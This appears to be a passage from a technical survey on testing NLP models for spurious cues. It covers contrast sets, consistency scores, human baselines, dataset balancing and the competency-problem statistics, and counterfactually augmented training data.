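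$$c = 1 - \big[(1 - a) + (1 - b) - w\big] = a + b - 1 + w$$

The lowest possible value is $a + b - 1$, when no pair contains two errors. For IMDb, this is 93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0%, slightly more than the reported 77.8%. Rounding alone cannot explain the difference, so the figures may not all cover the same reviews. Gardner and colleagues took the 488 pivots from Kaushik and colleagues' test set but do not state that the 93.8% refers to exactly those reviews. If it does, the discrepancy is only about one review.

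On that assumption, BERT almost never got both reviews in a pair wrong. In nearly all of the 22% of pairs it failed, it gave both reviews the same label. But given the two accuracies, consistency had to be between 78.0% and 84.2%, and it would have been about 79% if errors on the two reviews were unrelated. For IMDb, consistency therefore adds little information beyond the accuracies.

Consistency adds much more for parsing. In "The clerics demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". The expert changed it to "with great urgency", which belongs to "demanded". The parser's consistency was only 17.3%, below the 25% that random guessing between two words would give. This suggests that the parser was not simply guessing, even though its two accuracies average about 55%.

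A consistent pair has two correct answers and a pair with one error has one, so the share of pairs with exactly one error is 64.7 + 46.0 − 2 × 17.3 = 76.1%. If the parser chose between the same two words each time, it picked the same one in about three quarters of the pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it can almost never change its choice based on the rest of the phrase, which slightly overstates the result. They suspect that it relies on how strongly the verb and the noun are each associated with "with".

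BoolQ has larger sets, with 339 edited questions for 70 pivots. RoBERTa answered every question correctly in 59% of the sets, compared with the 17% or so expected if its errors had been spread at random. Its roughly 98 errors on edited questions must therefore fall in about 29 sets. RoBERTa may have tended to give the same answer to every question about a paragraph, or some paragraphs may have been difficult. Set size also matters when comparing datasets, because a model has more chances to make an error in a larger set.

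### How people do on the edited examples

A model might do worse on edited examples because they are harder or less clear than the originals. To check this, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four datasets, using at least 100 originals from each and one edited version of each original. Nobody answered questions they had written themselves.

| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | Drop for people | Drop for the model |
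|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

In ROPES, readers apply a general statement, such as a scientific cause and effect, to a new situation. On IMDb, the edits barely changed human performance. Gardner and colleagues do not report human consistency, but the formula above gives a range of 88.2% to 93.9% for IMDb, clearly higher than BERT's 77.8%.

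They describe human performance as similar on original and edited examples. This is less convincing for Quoref, where people lost almost half as many points as the model, so some of the model's drop probably comes from harder or less clear questions. They did not test people on DROP or BoolQ, so it is harder to tell how much of the 25.7-point drop on DROP comes from the model's weaknesses.

### Experts and crowd workers editing the same reviews

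To compare expert and crowd edits, Gardner and colleagues used the same reviews as Kaushik and colleagues. They also used the same BERT setup and training data. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT, trained on 19,000 original reviews, scored 93.2% on the originals and 88.3% on the crowd's revisions. Gardner and colleagues' BERT scored 93.8% on the originals, which suggests a training set of similar size, but only 84.2% on the experts' revisions.

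The experts' edits therefore seem to have been harder for BERT, which misclassified about 20 more reviews out of 488. The experts may have left more of the old cues in place or expressed the new opinion more subtly. But the two scores come from separate training runs, so a difference of this size could be partly due to chance.

Stronger models do not show the same gap. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) trained 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters on a range of tasks. The models' best sentiment accuracies were 94.5% on the crowd's revisions and 95.7% on the experts', the latter 0.3 points below the same model's accuracy on the ordinary test set.

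For most datasets, expert edits took one to three minutes per example, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Parsing took 10 to 15 minutes per example, because the editor had to find a suitable sentence and then redo part of its grammatical analysis. For IMDb, three people spent about 70 hours on 588 reviews, including 100 outside the test set. That is about seven minutes per review, including checking. A crowd worker took four or five minutes to revise a review, not counting checking.

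### What a failure says about cues

Because editors can write only a few of the possible variants of each pivot, a contrast set can show that a model gets some texts near the pivots wrong, but not that it gets all of them right. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, and they treat consistency as an upper limit on how well a model handles texts near a pivot.

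Testers also can't tell from a failure which cue the model used, or whether it used one. They still need label-preserving edits to find out.

Recording the purpose of each edit helps a little. Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 DROP edits into three groups. The model's F1 was 67.5 on questions with extra reasoning steps, 53.2 on those with reversed meanings and 47.3 on those with reordered events. Extra steps make a question harder for reasons unrelated to cues, yet the model did best on that group, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the overall drop. We would expect a low score on reordered events if the model relies on the order of the paragraph. However, this group has only about 25 questions, and Gardner and colleagues do not report how often wrong answers followed the paragraph's order.

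### Writing contrast sets by program

Gardner and colleagues doubted that a program could reliably change the correct label, but some grammatical changes have predictable effects. Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, used this to create contrast sets for SNLI and MultiNLI. Their program works in four steps:

1. It uses a hand-built grammar of English to analyze the sentence.
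2. It changes the analysis, for example by making the verb past or future or by adding "may".
3. It uses the same grammar to turn the new analysis back into sentences.
4. It keeps the sentence that GPT-2, an early language model, finds most probable.

Simple rules then determine the label. For example, "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano". If the premise becomes "Alice may be driving a car", the rule changes the label to neutral. The researchers tested RoBERTa-large, trained on ordinary MultiNLI pairs:

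| Edit | New label | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May" added to the premise | Neutral | 90.9% | 15.1% |
| Premise in the future, hypothesis in the past | Neutral | 93.2% | 5.4% |
| Both sentences made passive | Unchanged | 95.3% | 91.0% |
| Both rewritten as "It is Alice who …" | Unchanged | 91.9% | 85.2% |

The model was much more accurate on edits that preserve the label, as a model that ignores tense and "may" would be. Some of the new labels are doubtful, though. Three experts who checked 100 edited pairs agreed with 92% of the labels for label-preserving edits but only 76% for label-changing ones. For instance, "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating", despite the difference in tense. Wrong labels can't explain accuracies of 5% and 15%, but they affect how to interpret the next result.

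Li and colleagues added edited pairs to the training data, and accuracy on both label-changing edits rose to 99.1%. This is well above the rate at which the experts agreed with the labels, so the model probably learned the program's rules rather than how people understand the sentences. They acknowledge that the model may have memorized a trick, such as answering "neutral" whenever it sees "may". The program also could edit both sentences in only about a fifth of the pairs. Its grammar is more likely to fail on complicated sentences, so the sets may over-represent simple ones.

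A program can also edit reading comprehension questions. *Break, Perturb, Build* (2021) describes a method that breaks a question into reasoning steps and changes them. On the resulting DROP questions, the TASE model's F1 fell from 83.5 to 54.8, close to the drop that Gardner and colleagues found with a different model. Badly generated questions caused some of TASE's drop. Researchers have also used language models to write contrast sets, as in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024).

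### A human benchmark for consistency

In *CONDAQA*, Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) built a larger contrastive dataset about negation and measured human consistency directly. Crowd workers wrote three new versions of a Wikipedia passage. One paraphrased a negated statement, another changed what the negation applied to, and the third removed the negation. The workers then wrote questions and answered them for the original passage and each new version. A model counts as consistent on a question only if it answers correctly for all four passages.

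Contrary to Gardner and colleagues' advice, the researchers used crowd workers, but supervised them closely. The workers had to pass a qualification test and received more than 15 rounds of feedback over about seven months. Five other people then answered each test question. A question stayed in the test set only if at least four of the five agreed, except for a few "don't know" answers that the researchers checked themselves.

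| Method | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 47.8% | 1.4% |
| Model that sees only the question | 52.3% | 11.8% |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B, the best model | 73.3% | 42.2% |
| People | 91.9% | 81.6% |

Always giving the most common answer is correct almost half the time, but almost never correct on all four versions. People's consistency is 10 points below their accuracy, so 100% consistency is not a realistic target.

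UnifiedQA's errors also fit a model that responds too little to edits. Ravichander and colleagues took the questions that the model had answered correctly for the original passage and looked at its answers for a version in which the negation applied to something else. The model was right 91.0% of the time when the correct answer stayed the same, but only 63.2% of the time when it changed.

Small language models released since then have not closed this gap. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 without giving it examples from the dataset. Its accuracy was 58.9% and its consistency 14.8%, both well below UnifiedQA's 2022 scores, though UnifiedQA had the advantage of training on CondaQA. Tan and Blanco also gave RoBERTa-large extra training in predicting whether the next sentence of a text contains a negation. After training on CondaQA,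 its consistency was 33.4% with this extra training and 12.7% without it. None of these results show how the largest current models would perform.

### Large language models on contrast sets

HELM, a suite of tests for language models, uses the IMDb and BoolQ contrast sets to check whether a model changes its answer when the meaning changes. *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking* (2023) applied this test to ChatGPT, scoring each answer separately rather than requiring every answer in a set to be correct.

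*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a set of tests based on the European Union's AI Act, also includes both contrast sets but changes the BoolQ test. The model sees the original question with its correct answer, followed by the edited question, whose correct answer is always the opposite. A model that reversed the answer it had seen would score 100% without reading the paragraph, and one that copied it would score zero. The score may therefore reflect how a model responds to the answer it was shown rather than how well it understands the question.

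Gupta and colleagues measured the consistency of Flan-T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, after giving it an instruction and eight examples for each task. It was far more consistent than the 2020 models on IMDb, Quoref, ROPES and a dataset about time. On BoolQ and DROP, it did better than the older models on the original questions, but without a similar improvement in consistency. Consistency was high only on IMDb. Asking the model to reason step by step did not improve consistency on any dataset. The newer Llama 2 was less consistent on average.

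More recent consistency scores exist for a different kind of test. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 short logic questions from templates, each with four reworded versions. A typical edit turns a question about whether cats are mammals into "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" Most of the edits preserve the answer, though some reverse it. Gu and Chen tested these models in April 2026:

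| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Some of the gap is expected because the second column requires five correct answers instead of one. A model that answered each version correctly 98.9% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right 94.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 fell eight points short of that and GPT-5.4-mini fell 34 points short, so both models had difficulty with some of the rewording.

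Letting the models reason for longer raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4's unchanged at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on questions with several negations, but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about words such as "all" and "some". It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about such words, and Gu and Chen counted all of those answers as wrong. They checked the labels themselves but did not test other people. A few of the "Cannot be determined" answers may have been defensible, because "all" implies "some" only if the things in question exist.

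The results show that recent models can still answer a question correctly and then fail a logically equivalent version. These results are weaker evidence about spurious cues, because stacked negations are hard for people too and Gu and Chen did not select words that predict an answer in training data. They also can't replace new scores on the expert-written IMDb or DROP sets, which contain more natural text.

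### Contrast sets in the training data

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?* that public test sets can end up in the training data of later models. Gardner and colleagues released their contrast sets in 2020, so a language model trained on web text since then may have seen both the texts and their labels. It could then answer correctly from memory, and high consistency would be weak evidence of how it handles new edits.

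Memorizing only the originals could have the opposite effect. If a model repeats the old label for a familiar text, as GPT-3 may have done with MultiNLI, its score on the originals will be too high and its score on the edited versions too low. The gap between the two scores would then overstate the model's reliance on cues in the text.

Gupta and colleagues' best score on the unedited IMDb pivots may be an example of this first kind of inflation, since some of the pivots may have been in the model's training data. The score was 99.6%, 4.3 points above the same model's ordinary test accuracy. But they also report 99.6% for the pivots and edited reviews combined, which seems impossible if no model scored above 95.7% on the edited reviews, so one of the figures may be wrong. Flan-T5 had a clearer advantage because its developers had trained it on the training data for all of these tasks except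 CondaQA.

A developer can avoid the problem by writing new contrast sets from texts published after the model's training data were collected, and keeping them private. At one to three minutes per example, a set of 200 would take between three and ten hours to write. Comparing a model's scores on the new set and a public one would also give some indication of whether the model has memorized the public set, provided people find the two sets equally difficult.

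## When a word's link to the label is spurious, and when editing removes it

Testing a classifier for spurious cues requires deciding which words count as spurious. "Horror" in a film review is an easy case, because a film's genre does not determine what the reviewer thought of it. "Not" is harder because it often turns an entailment into a contradiction, and "amazing" is harder because it seems like a word a sentiment classifier should use. Researchers disagree about such words, so they give different advice about which words to edit and how a model should respond.

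### The case against every single-word link

The strictest answer comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. Their argument has four steps:

1. Context can change what any word contributes to a text. "Amazing" can appear in a negative review because of negation, metaphor or sarcasm.
2. Competent readers know this, so they judge a review by how its words work together.
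3. A dataset that tests this ability should therefore give a model no advantage for looking at single words.
4. Any link between a single word and a label is therefore spurious, even if the same link exists in reviews outside the dataset.

They call a task that meets the third condition a competency problem. If $L$ is the set of labels, every word $w$ must satisfy

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{1}{|L|} \quad \text{for every label } l$$

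In sentiment analysis with two labels, half of the texts containing "amazing" would have to be negative. In NLI, a third of the pairs containing "not" would have to be entailments.

Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" usually signals praise and that a system built only to classify reviews accurately would benefit from using it. Their claim is about testing whether a machine understands language. Even so, the third step is open to doubt, because a reader can treat "amazing" as evidence of praise and still notice "hardly" in front of it. Using a word as evidence is a mistake only if the model then ignores the context.

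One of their examples also shows that a strong link can be legitimate. In a parsing dataset, they treated each verb-preposition pair as a single feature and checked whether it predicts which word a phrase belongs to. A phrase with "of" almost never belongs to the verb "have", so this pair nearly determines the answer. They do not count it as an artifact, because the link comes from English grammar.

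### A statistical test for single words

No real dataset is perfectly balanced, so Gardner and colleagues test whether a word's link to a label is stronger than chance would explain. They use a z-statistic:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat{p}$ is the share of those occurrences that go with the label, and $p_0$ is the share expected without any link. Suppose a word occurs in 400 NLI pairs and half of them are contradictions, compared with an expected third:

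$$z = \frac{0.500 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 400}} = \frac{0.167}{0.0236} \approx 7.1$$

Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI, so they needed a strict threshold to avoid flagging many words by chance. Their correction requires a z of about 5, which this word easily exceeds. If it occurred in only 40 pairs, half of them contradictions, z would be 2.2 and the word would not be flagged.

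Pointwise mutual information would be the same in both cases, because it ignores how much data supports the link. The z-statistic also flags common words that lean only slightly toward a label, so a high z doesn't imply a strong cue. "For" and "to" had the highest scores for neutral in SNLI. A word that occurs in 40,000 pairs would pass the threshold even if only 34.6% of those pairs were contradictions, and using it would help a model very little.

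To test whether models learn these weaker links, Gardner and colleagues took ALBERT, a compact pretrained model, trained on SNLI, and gave it a single word as one sentence and left the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The average probability the model gave the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Because both groups consist of lone words, the comparison controls for some of the oddness of the input. Still, as they acknowledge, a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

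Researchers still use the test. *ToMATO* (2025) presents a benchmark of whether language models can work out what characters are thinking, and reports that it has the fewest words with a z beyond ±1.96 among four benchmarks. That threshold would flag about 5% of words by chance, and smaller datasets tend to have fewer flagged words because z grows with the square root of $n$.

Román Jaimes ranked two-word phrases in SNLI with a variant of the standard score that uses the logarithm of a phrase's frequency, so that very common phrases do not dominate the list. For each of the top 15 phrases for contradiction, more than 85% of occurrences were in contradictions. The list included several negations that did not appear with the standard score.

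### Counting what an edit does to a word

To work out when editing removes a link, Gardner and colleagues need a model of how the link arose. They imagine a writer who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever an example contains a certain word and is negative, the writer discards it with probability $r$ and draws another. Among the examples that remain, the share of positive ones among those with the word is

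$$p(\text{positive} \mid w) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With $r = 0.8$, a word that would have occurred in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews ends up in 100 positive and 20 negative ones, so 83% of the reviews containing it are positive. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome is similar to that of real writing, not that people write this way. Collecting more reviews from the same writers would not weaken the link, because the positive share would stay at 83% while z kept rising.

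Now suppose that editors change these reviews. Two quantities describe their work, both measured on edited texts that contain the word:

- $s$ is the share whose label the edit changed.
- $e$ is the share that did not contain the word before the edit.

Gardner and colleagues assume that words occur independently of one another, and that $s$ and $e$ are independent of the words and of each other. The share of positive texts among the edited texts with the word is then

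$$p_{\text{edited}}(\text{positive} \mid w) = \frac{1 - r\left(s - es + \frac{e}{2}\right)}{2 - r}$$

Setting this to one half and simplifying gives

$$r\,(1 - e)\,(1 - 2s) = 0$$

At least one of the three factors must be zero, so there are three ways to get unbiased data:

- **$r = 0$.** The original data had no bias, so there was nothing to fix.
- **$e = 1$.** Every edited text with the word lacked it before. The word now appears only in texts that had no link to it. An editor could do this for one word by deleting it everywhere and inserting it into randomly chosen other texts, but doing it for the whole vocabulary would produce nonsense.
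- **$s = \frac{1}{2}$.** The edit changes the label half of the time. Gardner and colleagues consider this the only practical option.

The third condition may seem to conflict with the work of Kaushik and colleagues, whose crowd workers changed the label of every review. The explanation is that the result covers only the edited texts, while counterfactually augmented data (CAD) also include the originals. Here are the counts for the word in 100 positive and 20 negative reviews, with the number of positive reviews first:

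| What the editors do with all 120 reviews | Edited reviews alone | Originals and edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Change every label and keep the word | 20 / 100 | **120 / 120** |
| Change half of the labels and keep the word | **60 / 60** | 160 / 80 |
| Change every label, but delete the word from 40 of the positive reviews | 20 / 60 | 120 / 80 |

Changing every label cancels the link in the combined set, as it did with the crowd's revised reviews. Changing half of the labels balances the edited reviews but leaves the combined set at 67% positive. The advice to change half of the labels therefore suits a dataset made only of edited texts, but for CAD, editors should change every label.

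In the last row, the editors removed the word from 40 of the 100 positive reviews while making them negative. The combined set is 60% positive, so the link is weaker but has not disappeared, and its z falls from 7.3 to 2.8.

Editors are most likely to delete words that express an opinion. When they turn praise into criticism, they will often remove "amazing" but have little reason to remove "horror". Revising reviews therefore tends to erase the links between irrelevant words and the label, while preserving some of the links for meaningful words. Preserving those links is a failure under the competency standard, but an advantage for anyone who thinks a classifier should use "amazing".

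### Real edits and the assumptions behind the result

Gardner and colleagues checked their result on the contrast sets from 2020. For the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, the median $s$ across words was 0.43, close to one half. Many words in the original questions were linked to the answer "yes", but almost none in the edited questions had a detectable link to either answer. This fits the theory, but the edited set is small, so most words may occur too rarely for the test to detect one.

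For the IMDb reviews, $s$ was 1 for every word, and the links looked about as strong in the edited reviews as in the originals. The formula also predicts this, because if every label changes and the words stay the same, each link reverses without getting weaker.

Gardner and colleagues warn that no human editing could meet their independence assumptions. The last row of the table violates them, because whether the editors delete the word depends on the label they start with. Gardner and colleagues recommend treating the result as a guideline, which means changing the label about half of the time, not tying that choice to particular words, and continuing to check the new data for links between words and labels. They corrected the result after publication because Sarthak Jain had found an error in the original proof, so older copies of the paper give a different condition.

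Another option is to remove examples instead of editing them. Gardner and colleagues tested SNLI pairs that an earlier method had selected as "ambiguous" and found far fewer links between words and labels than in a random sample of the same size. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) describes a more direct method, z-filtering. A program builds a new dataset in batches and at each step discards examples with features already linked to a label. Filtering takes little effort, but it can remove a word almost entirely. Nearly every SNLI pair with "nobody" is a contradiction, so a strict filter would discard most of them, and a model trained on the rest would learn little about the word.

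### Predicting the label and changing it

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that the competency standard treats very different words alike. In "The pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might predict a positive label. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" would not change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would reverse it.

He separates two properties. A word is uninformative if knowing that it occurs does not help predict the label, which is what Gardner and colleagues require. The label is counterfactually invariant to a word if changing the word never changes the correct label. Counterfactual invariance comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), which applies it to a model's predictions. In one of its examples, a model meant to predict something other than a product review's sentiment changes its prediction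 when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!" A word like "great" can therefore be a legitimate cue in one task and a spurious one in another.

Eisenstein shows with a toy grammar that neither property implies the other:

| | Changing the word never changes the label | Changing the word can change the label |
|---|---|---|
| **The word predicts the label** | "Pizza", if pizza gets better reviews than sushi | "Delicious", if few reviews use negation |
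| **The word does not predict the label** | "Pizza", if both foods get equally good reviews | "Delicious", if half of all reviews use negation |

An example for the upper left cell is a set of 100 reviews in which 40 praise pizza, 10 criticize pizza, 10 praise sushi and 40 criticize sushi. A review that mentions pizza is 80% likely to be positive, although swapping the foods would not change any reviewer's verdict.

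Four equally common sentences give an example of the lower right cell. "It was delicious" and "It wasn't disappointing" are positive, while "It was disappointing" and "It wasn't delicious" are negative. "Was", "wasn't", "delicious" and "disappointing" each occur equally often with both labels, so no single word helps predict the label. But swapping "was" with "wasn't", or "delicious" with "disappointing", reverses the label.

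If 90% of positive reviews say "was delicious" and 90% of negative ones say "was disappointing", with the rest using negation, then a review containing "delicious" is 90% likely to be positive. Removing that link would require half of all reviewers to use negation, which real reviewers do not do. Gardner and colleagues attribute such links to bias in how people produce data, but this one can arise simply because people usually express praise directly.

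Eisenstein concludes that efforts to remove cues should target words that predict the label but cannot change it. A tester would swap "pizza" for "sushi" and expect the same answer, then swap "was" for "wasn't" and expect a different one. Someone who knows the task has to choose the target words, because "pizza" and "delicious" may have identical counts and counting alone cannot distinguish them.

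Researchers can reduce the need for this judgment by collecting data from several sources and distrusting links that vary between them. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested a training method of this kind, Invariant Risk Minimization. They trained a simple classifier on top of DistilBERT with two sets of texts in which a cue agreed with the label at different rates, for example 70% and 90%, then tested it on texts where the cue's link to the label was reversed. Across nine combinations of dataset and cue, the method beat ordinary training by 7 to 58 points on the reversed test but scored 2 to 12 points lower on texts like those in training.

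These cues were mostly artificial. When Grunenwald and colleagues used actors' names, which carry some meaning in reviews, they had to adjust the method's strength carefully. Genuine words may cause the same difficulty. If one group of reviewers uses more sarcasm than another, the link between "amazing" and praise will also vary between the groups, even though the word is relevant in both.

### Necessary words that do not settle the answer

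Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe the role of words like "not" more precisely. They use two probabilities from research on causation:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else that fits the sentence replaced the word.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the label in question.

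A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant. "Not" scores high on necessity. For example, if the premise describes a sum that grows over time, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, but removing "not" removes the contradiction. "Not" scores low on sufficiency because adding it to an arbitrary premise and hypothesis will not reliably create a contradiction.

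To estimate necessity, the researchers had RoBERTa-large replace the feature in 20 random examples, then labeled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for shared words and 0 for punctuation. With so few examples, the estimates for negation and shared words are rough, but the gap between them and punctuation is convincing.

The same word can be necessary in one text and irrelevant in another. If the premise is "The woman was happy" and in the hypothesis she angrily says "This will not work!", removing "not" leaves the contradiction in place, because the anger causes it. A film title is usually irrelevant to sentiment, but it matters if a reviewer writes that a film is on a level with *Titanic*. Editors therefore have to check each text and cannot rely on a fixed list of spurious words.

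Joshi and colleagues test irrelevant words with label-preserving edits. They test necessary words with label-changing edits that keep the word, since replacing it may change the correct answer. They also warn that the new wording in a label-changing edit can itself be difficult, so a model may fail for reasons unrelated to the word that was kept.

They demonstrate the problem with shared words, which models often treat as a sign of entailment. HANS, a test set from 2019, contains pairs whose hypotheses use only words from the premise. Joshi and colleagues compared it with MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise. The table gives accuracy on pairs that are not entailments, where following the cue leads to the wrong answer:

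| Model trained on MultiNLI | HANS | MultiNLI pairs with many shared words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa seems to rely heavily on shared words on the first test but hardly at all on the second. HANS also requires skills such as understanding passive sentences, which are rare in MultiNLI. Neither score alone shows how much the model relies on the cue.

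The distinction between irrelevant and necessary cues also affects training. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on label-balanced pairs with many shared words, and it did poorly on pairs with few. When they repeated this with hypotheses ending in "!!", its accuracy was nearly the same on pairs with and without the punctuation. Balancing removes the reason to rely on an irrelevant cue, but it does not teach a model everything it needs to use a necessary one. Some entailments with few shared words depend on facts about the world, such as northern Canada being cold.

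Removing information about shared words, a necessary cue, from the model's internal representation sharply reduced accuracy on the pairs that break the pattern, while removing information about "!!" had little effect.

Joshi and colleagues doubted that changing the data would fix such cues, and hoped that large language models would handle unusual combinations better. Gu and Chen's 2026 results partly support that hope, since GPT-5.4 handled several negations much better when it could reason for longer.

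### How strongly should a model respond?

If a model should neither ignore "not" nor follow it blindly, the word must have some right amount of influence on the prediction. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) proposes that a feature should affect the prediction as much as it affects the correct label. Their example is a rating such as "8/10" in a film review, which can mislead a classifier when the text is clearly negative but helps when the text is ambiguous.

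They define the true effect $\tau$ as the average change in the correct label when the feature is added and everything else stays the same. The model's average change in prediction $f$ should match it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{text with feature}) - f(\text{text without it})\big] = \tau$$

If adding "8/10" raised the share of positive gold labels by 10 percentage points, it should also raise the model's average probability of "positive" by 10 points. An irrelevant word has no effect on the gold labels ($\tau = 0$), so adding it should not change the model's predictions. This condition only compares averages, so a model could meet it even if its probability changes too much on some texts and too little on others.

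Bansal and Sharma estimate $\tau$ from the training data and use it to label automatically edited texts, which they add to the training set. On toxic comments and IMDb reviews, their method reduced reliance on the cue and had the highest overall accuracy of the methods they compared. Estimating $\tau$ is hard when a word almost never occurs in certain texts. "Kill", for example, is rare in accounts of happy events, so the data contain little evidence of its effect there. Human-labeled edits can provide this evidence directly, but they cost more than automatic ones.

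### How far balancing can go

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words does too little to remove spurious cues and that balancing everything would do too much. Their first point rests on a tiny training set:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

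Every word occurs once with each label, so this set meets the competency standard. But a model can still memorize the two-word phrases. It would then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

Balancing two-word phrases as well would require "not good" to appear equally often in positive and negative texts. The same then applies to three-word phrases, and so on. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, nothing in the texts helps a classifier predict the label.

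Gardner and colleagues asked only that single words be balanced, so the extreme case does not refute them. But their main reason, that context can reverse a word's meaning, applies to phrases too, since sarcasm can reverse "very good" as easily as "good". They concede that the choice of which features count as simple is somewhat arbitrary, and Schwartz and Stanovsky's example shows why that choice matters.

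Second, some links between words and labels reflect useful knowledge. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who learns only that someone received one will reasonably assume that the person was pleased. Schwartz and Stanovsky call this a fallback meaning, and a perfectly balanced dataset would prevent a model from learning it.

They therefore recommend adding texts in which context changes a word's usual meaning, as in negation, sarcasm and metaphor. An editor would keep "amazing" and write a context that reverses it. The model should follow the context if there is one, and otherwise use the word's usual meaning or decline to answer. Their example of a text where it should decline is "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". RoBERTa-large labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three salience methods ranked "great" or "surprise" among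 the most influential words. One sentence cannot show how common the problem is, but an ordinary two-label test would never reveal it.

They also suggest using few or no training examples, so that a model has less chance to learn a dataset's cues. This avoids teaching the model habits such as those of the SNLI crowd workers, but it can still pick up cues from its original training text or from the examples in a prompt.

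Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, where they support balancing. A link between gender and profession may be real in the data and still be harmful in a system that translates texts or makes financial decisions. Bansal and Sharma similarly allow developers to set a feature's target effect to zero for fairness, regardless of the data. An editor would then swap "he" and "she" and expect the same prediction, even if the original word made the model's guess more accurate.

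## Training on revised examples

Training on both original and revised film reviews, known as counterfactually augmented data (CAD), canceled the link between "horror" and bad reviews. It also usually made classifiers more accurate on product reviews and Twitter posts. The classifiers may have stopped relying on spurious cues, which should help wherever those cues are misleading. Or they may have learned to recognize the kinds of edits the workers made, which should help mainly on texts edited the same way.

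### Why revised examples might help

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) argued for the first explanation in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They began with a simple model of how a classifier comes to rely on a cue. Let $x_1$ be the evidence of a reviewer's opinion, $x_2$ a cue such as genre, and $y$ the label. The label depends only on $x_1$, but a hidden factor influences both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the two are correlated. If $x_1$ is measured without error, a linear regression gives $x_2$ a weight of zero.

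Now suppose that the regression sees $x_1$ with a random error of variance $v$. If every other variance and coefficient in the model is 1, the weights become

$$w_1 = \frac{3}{3 + 2v}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{v}{3 + 2v}$$

Without any error, the weights are 1 and 0. With $v = 1$, they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as the error grows they approach 0 and 0.5. The cue gains weight because it supplies some of the information lost to the error. Kaushik and colleagues argue that something similar happens in a network trained on a limited number of texts, since it represents their meaning only imperfectly. In CAD, each text appears with both labels while $x_2$ stays the same, so the cue no longer helps to predict the label.

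The model also makes a prediction. If the words that workers edited correspond to $x_1$, replacing them with random words in the training data should push a classifier toward the cues and hurt it on other kinds of text. Replacing the unedited words should do less damage there. The researchers tested this on 1,707 original film reviews and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers lost or gained:

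| Words replaced in training | SVM, IMDb | SVM, Yelp | BERT, IMDb | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edited words | −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| All unedited words | −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The workers had changed only about 14% of the words, so replacing the unedited ones destroyed most of each review. This still did much less damage on Yelp than replacing the edited words, which is good evidence that the edited words carry most of the information that transfers to other reviews. The results no longer fit the prediction when a program chose the words using a classifier's attention or gradients.

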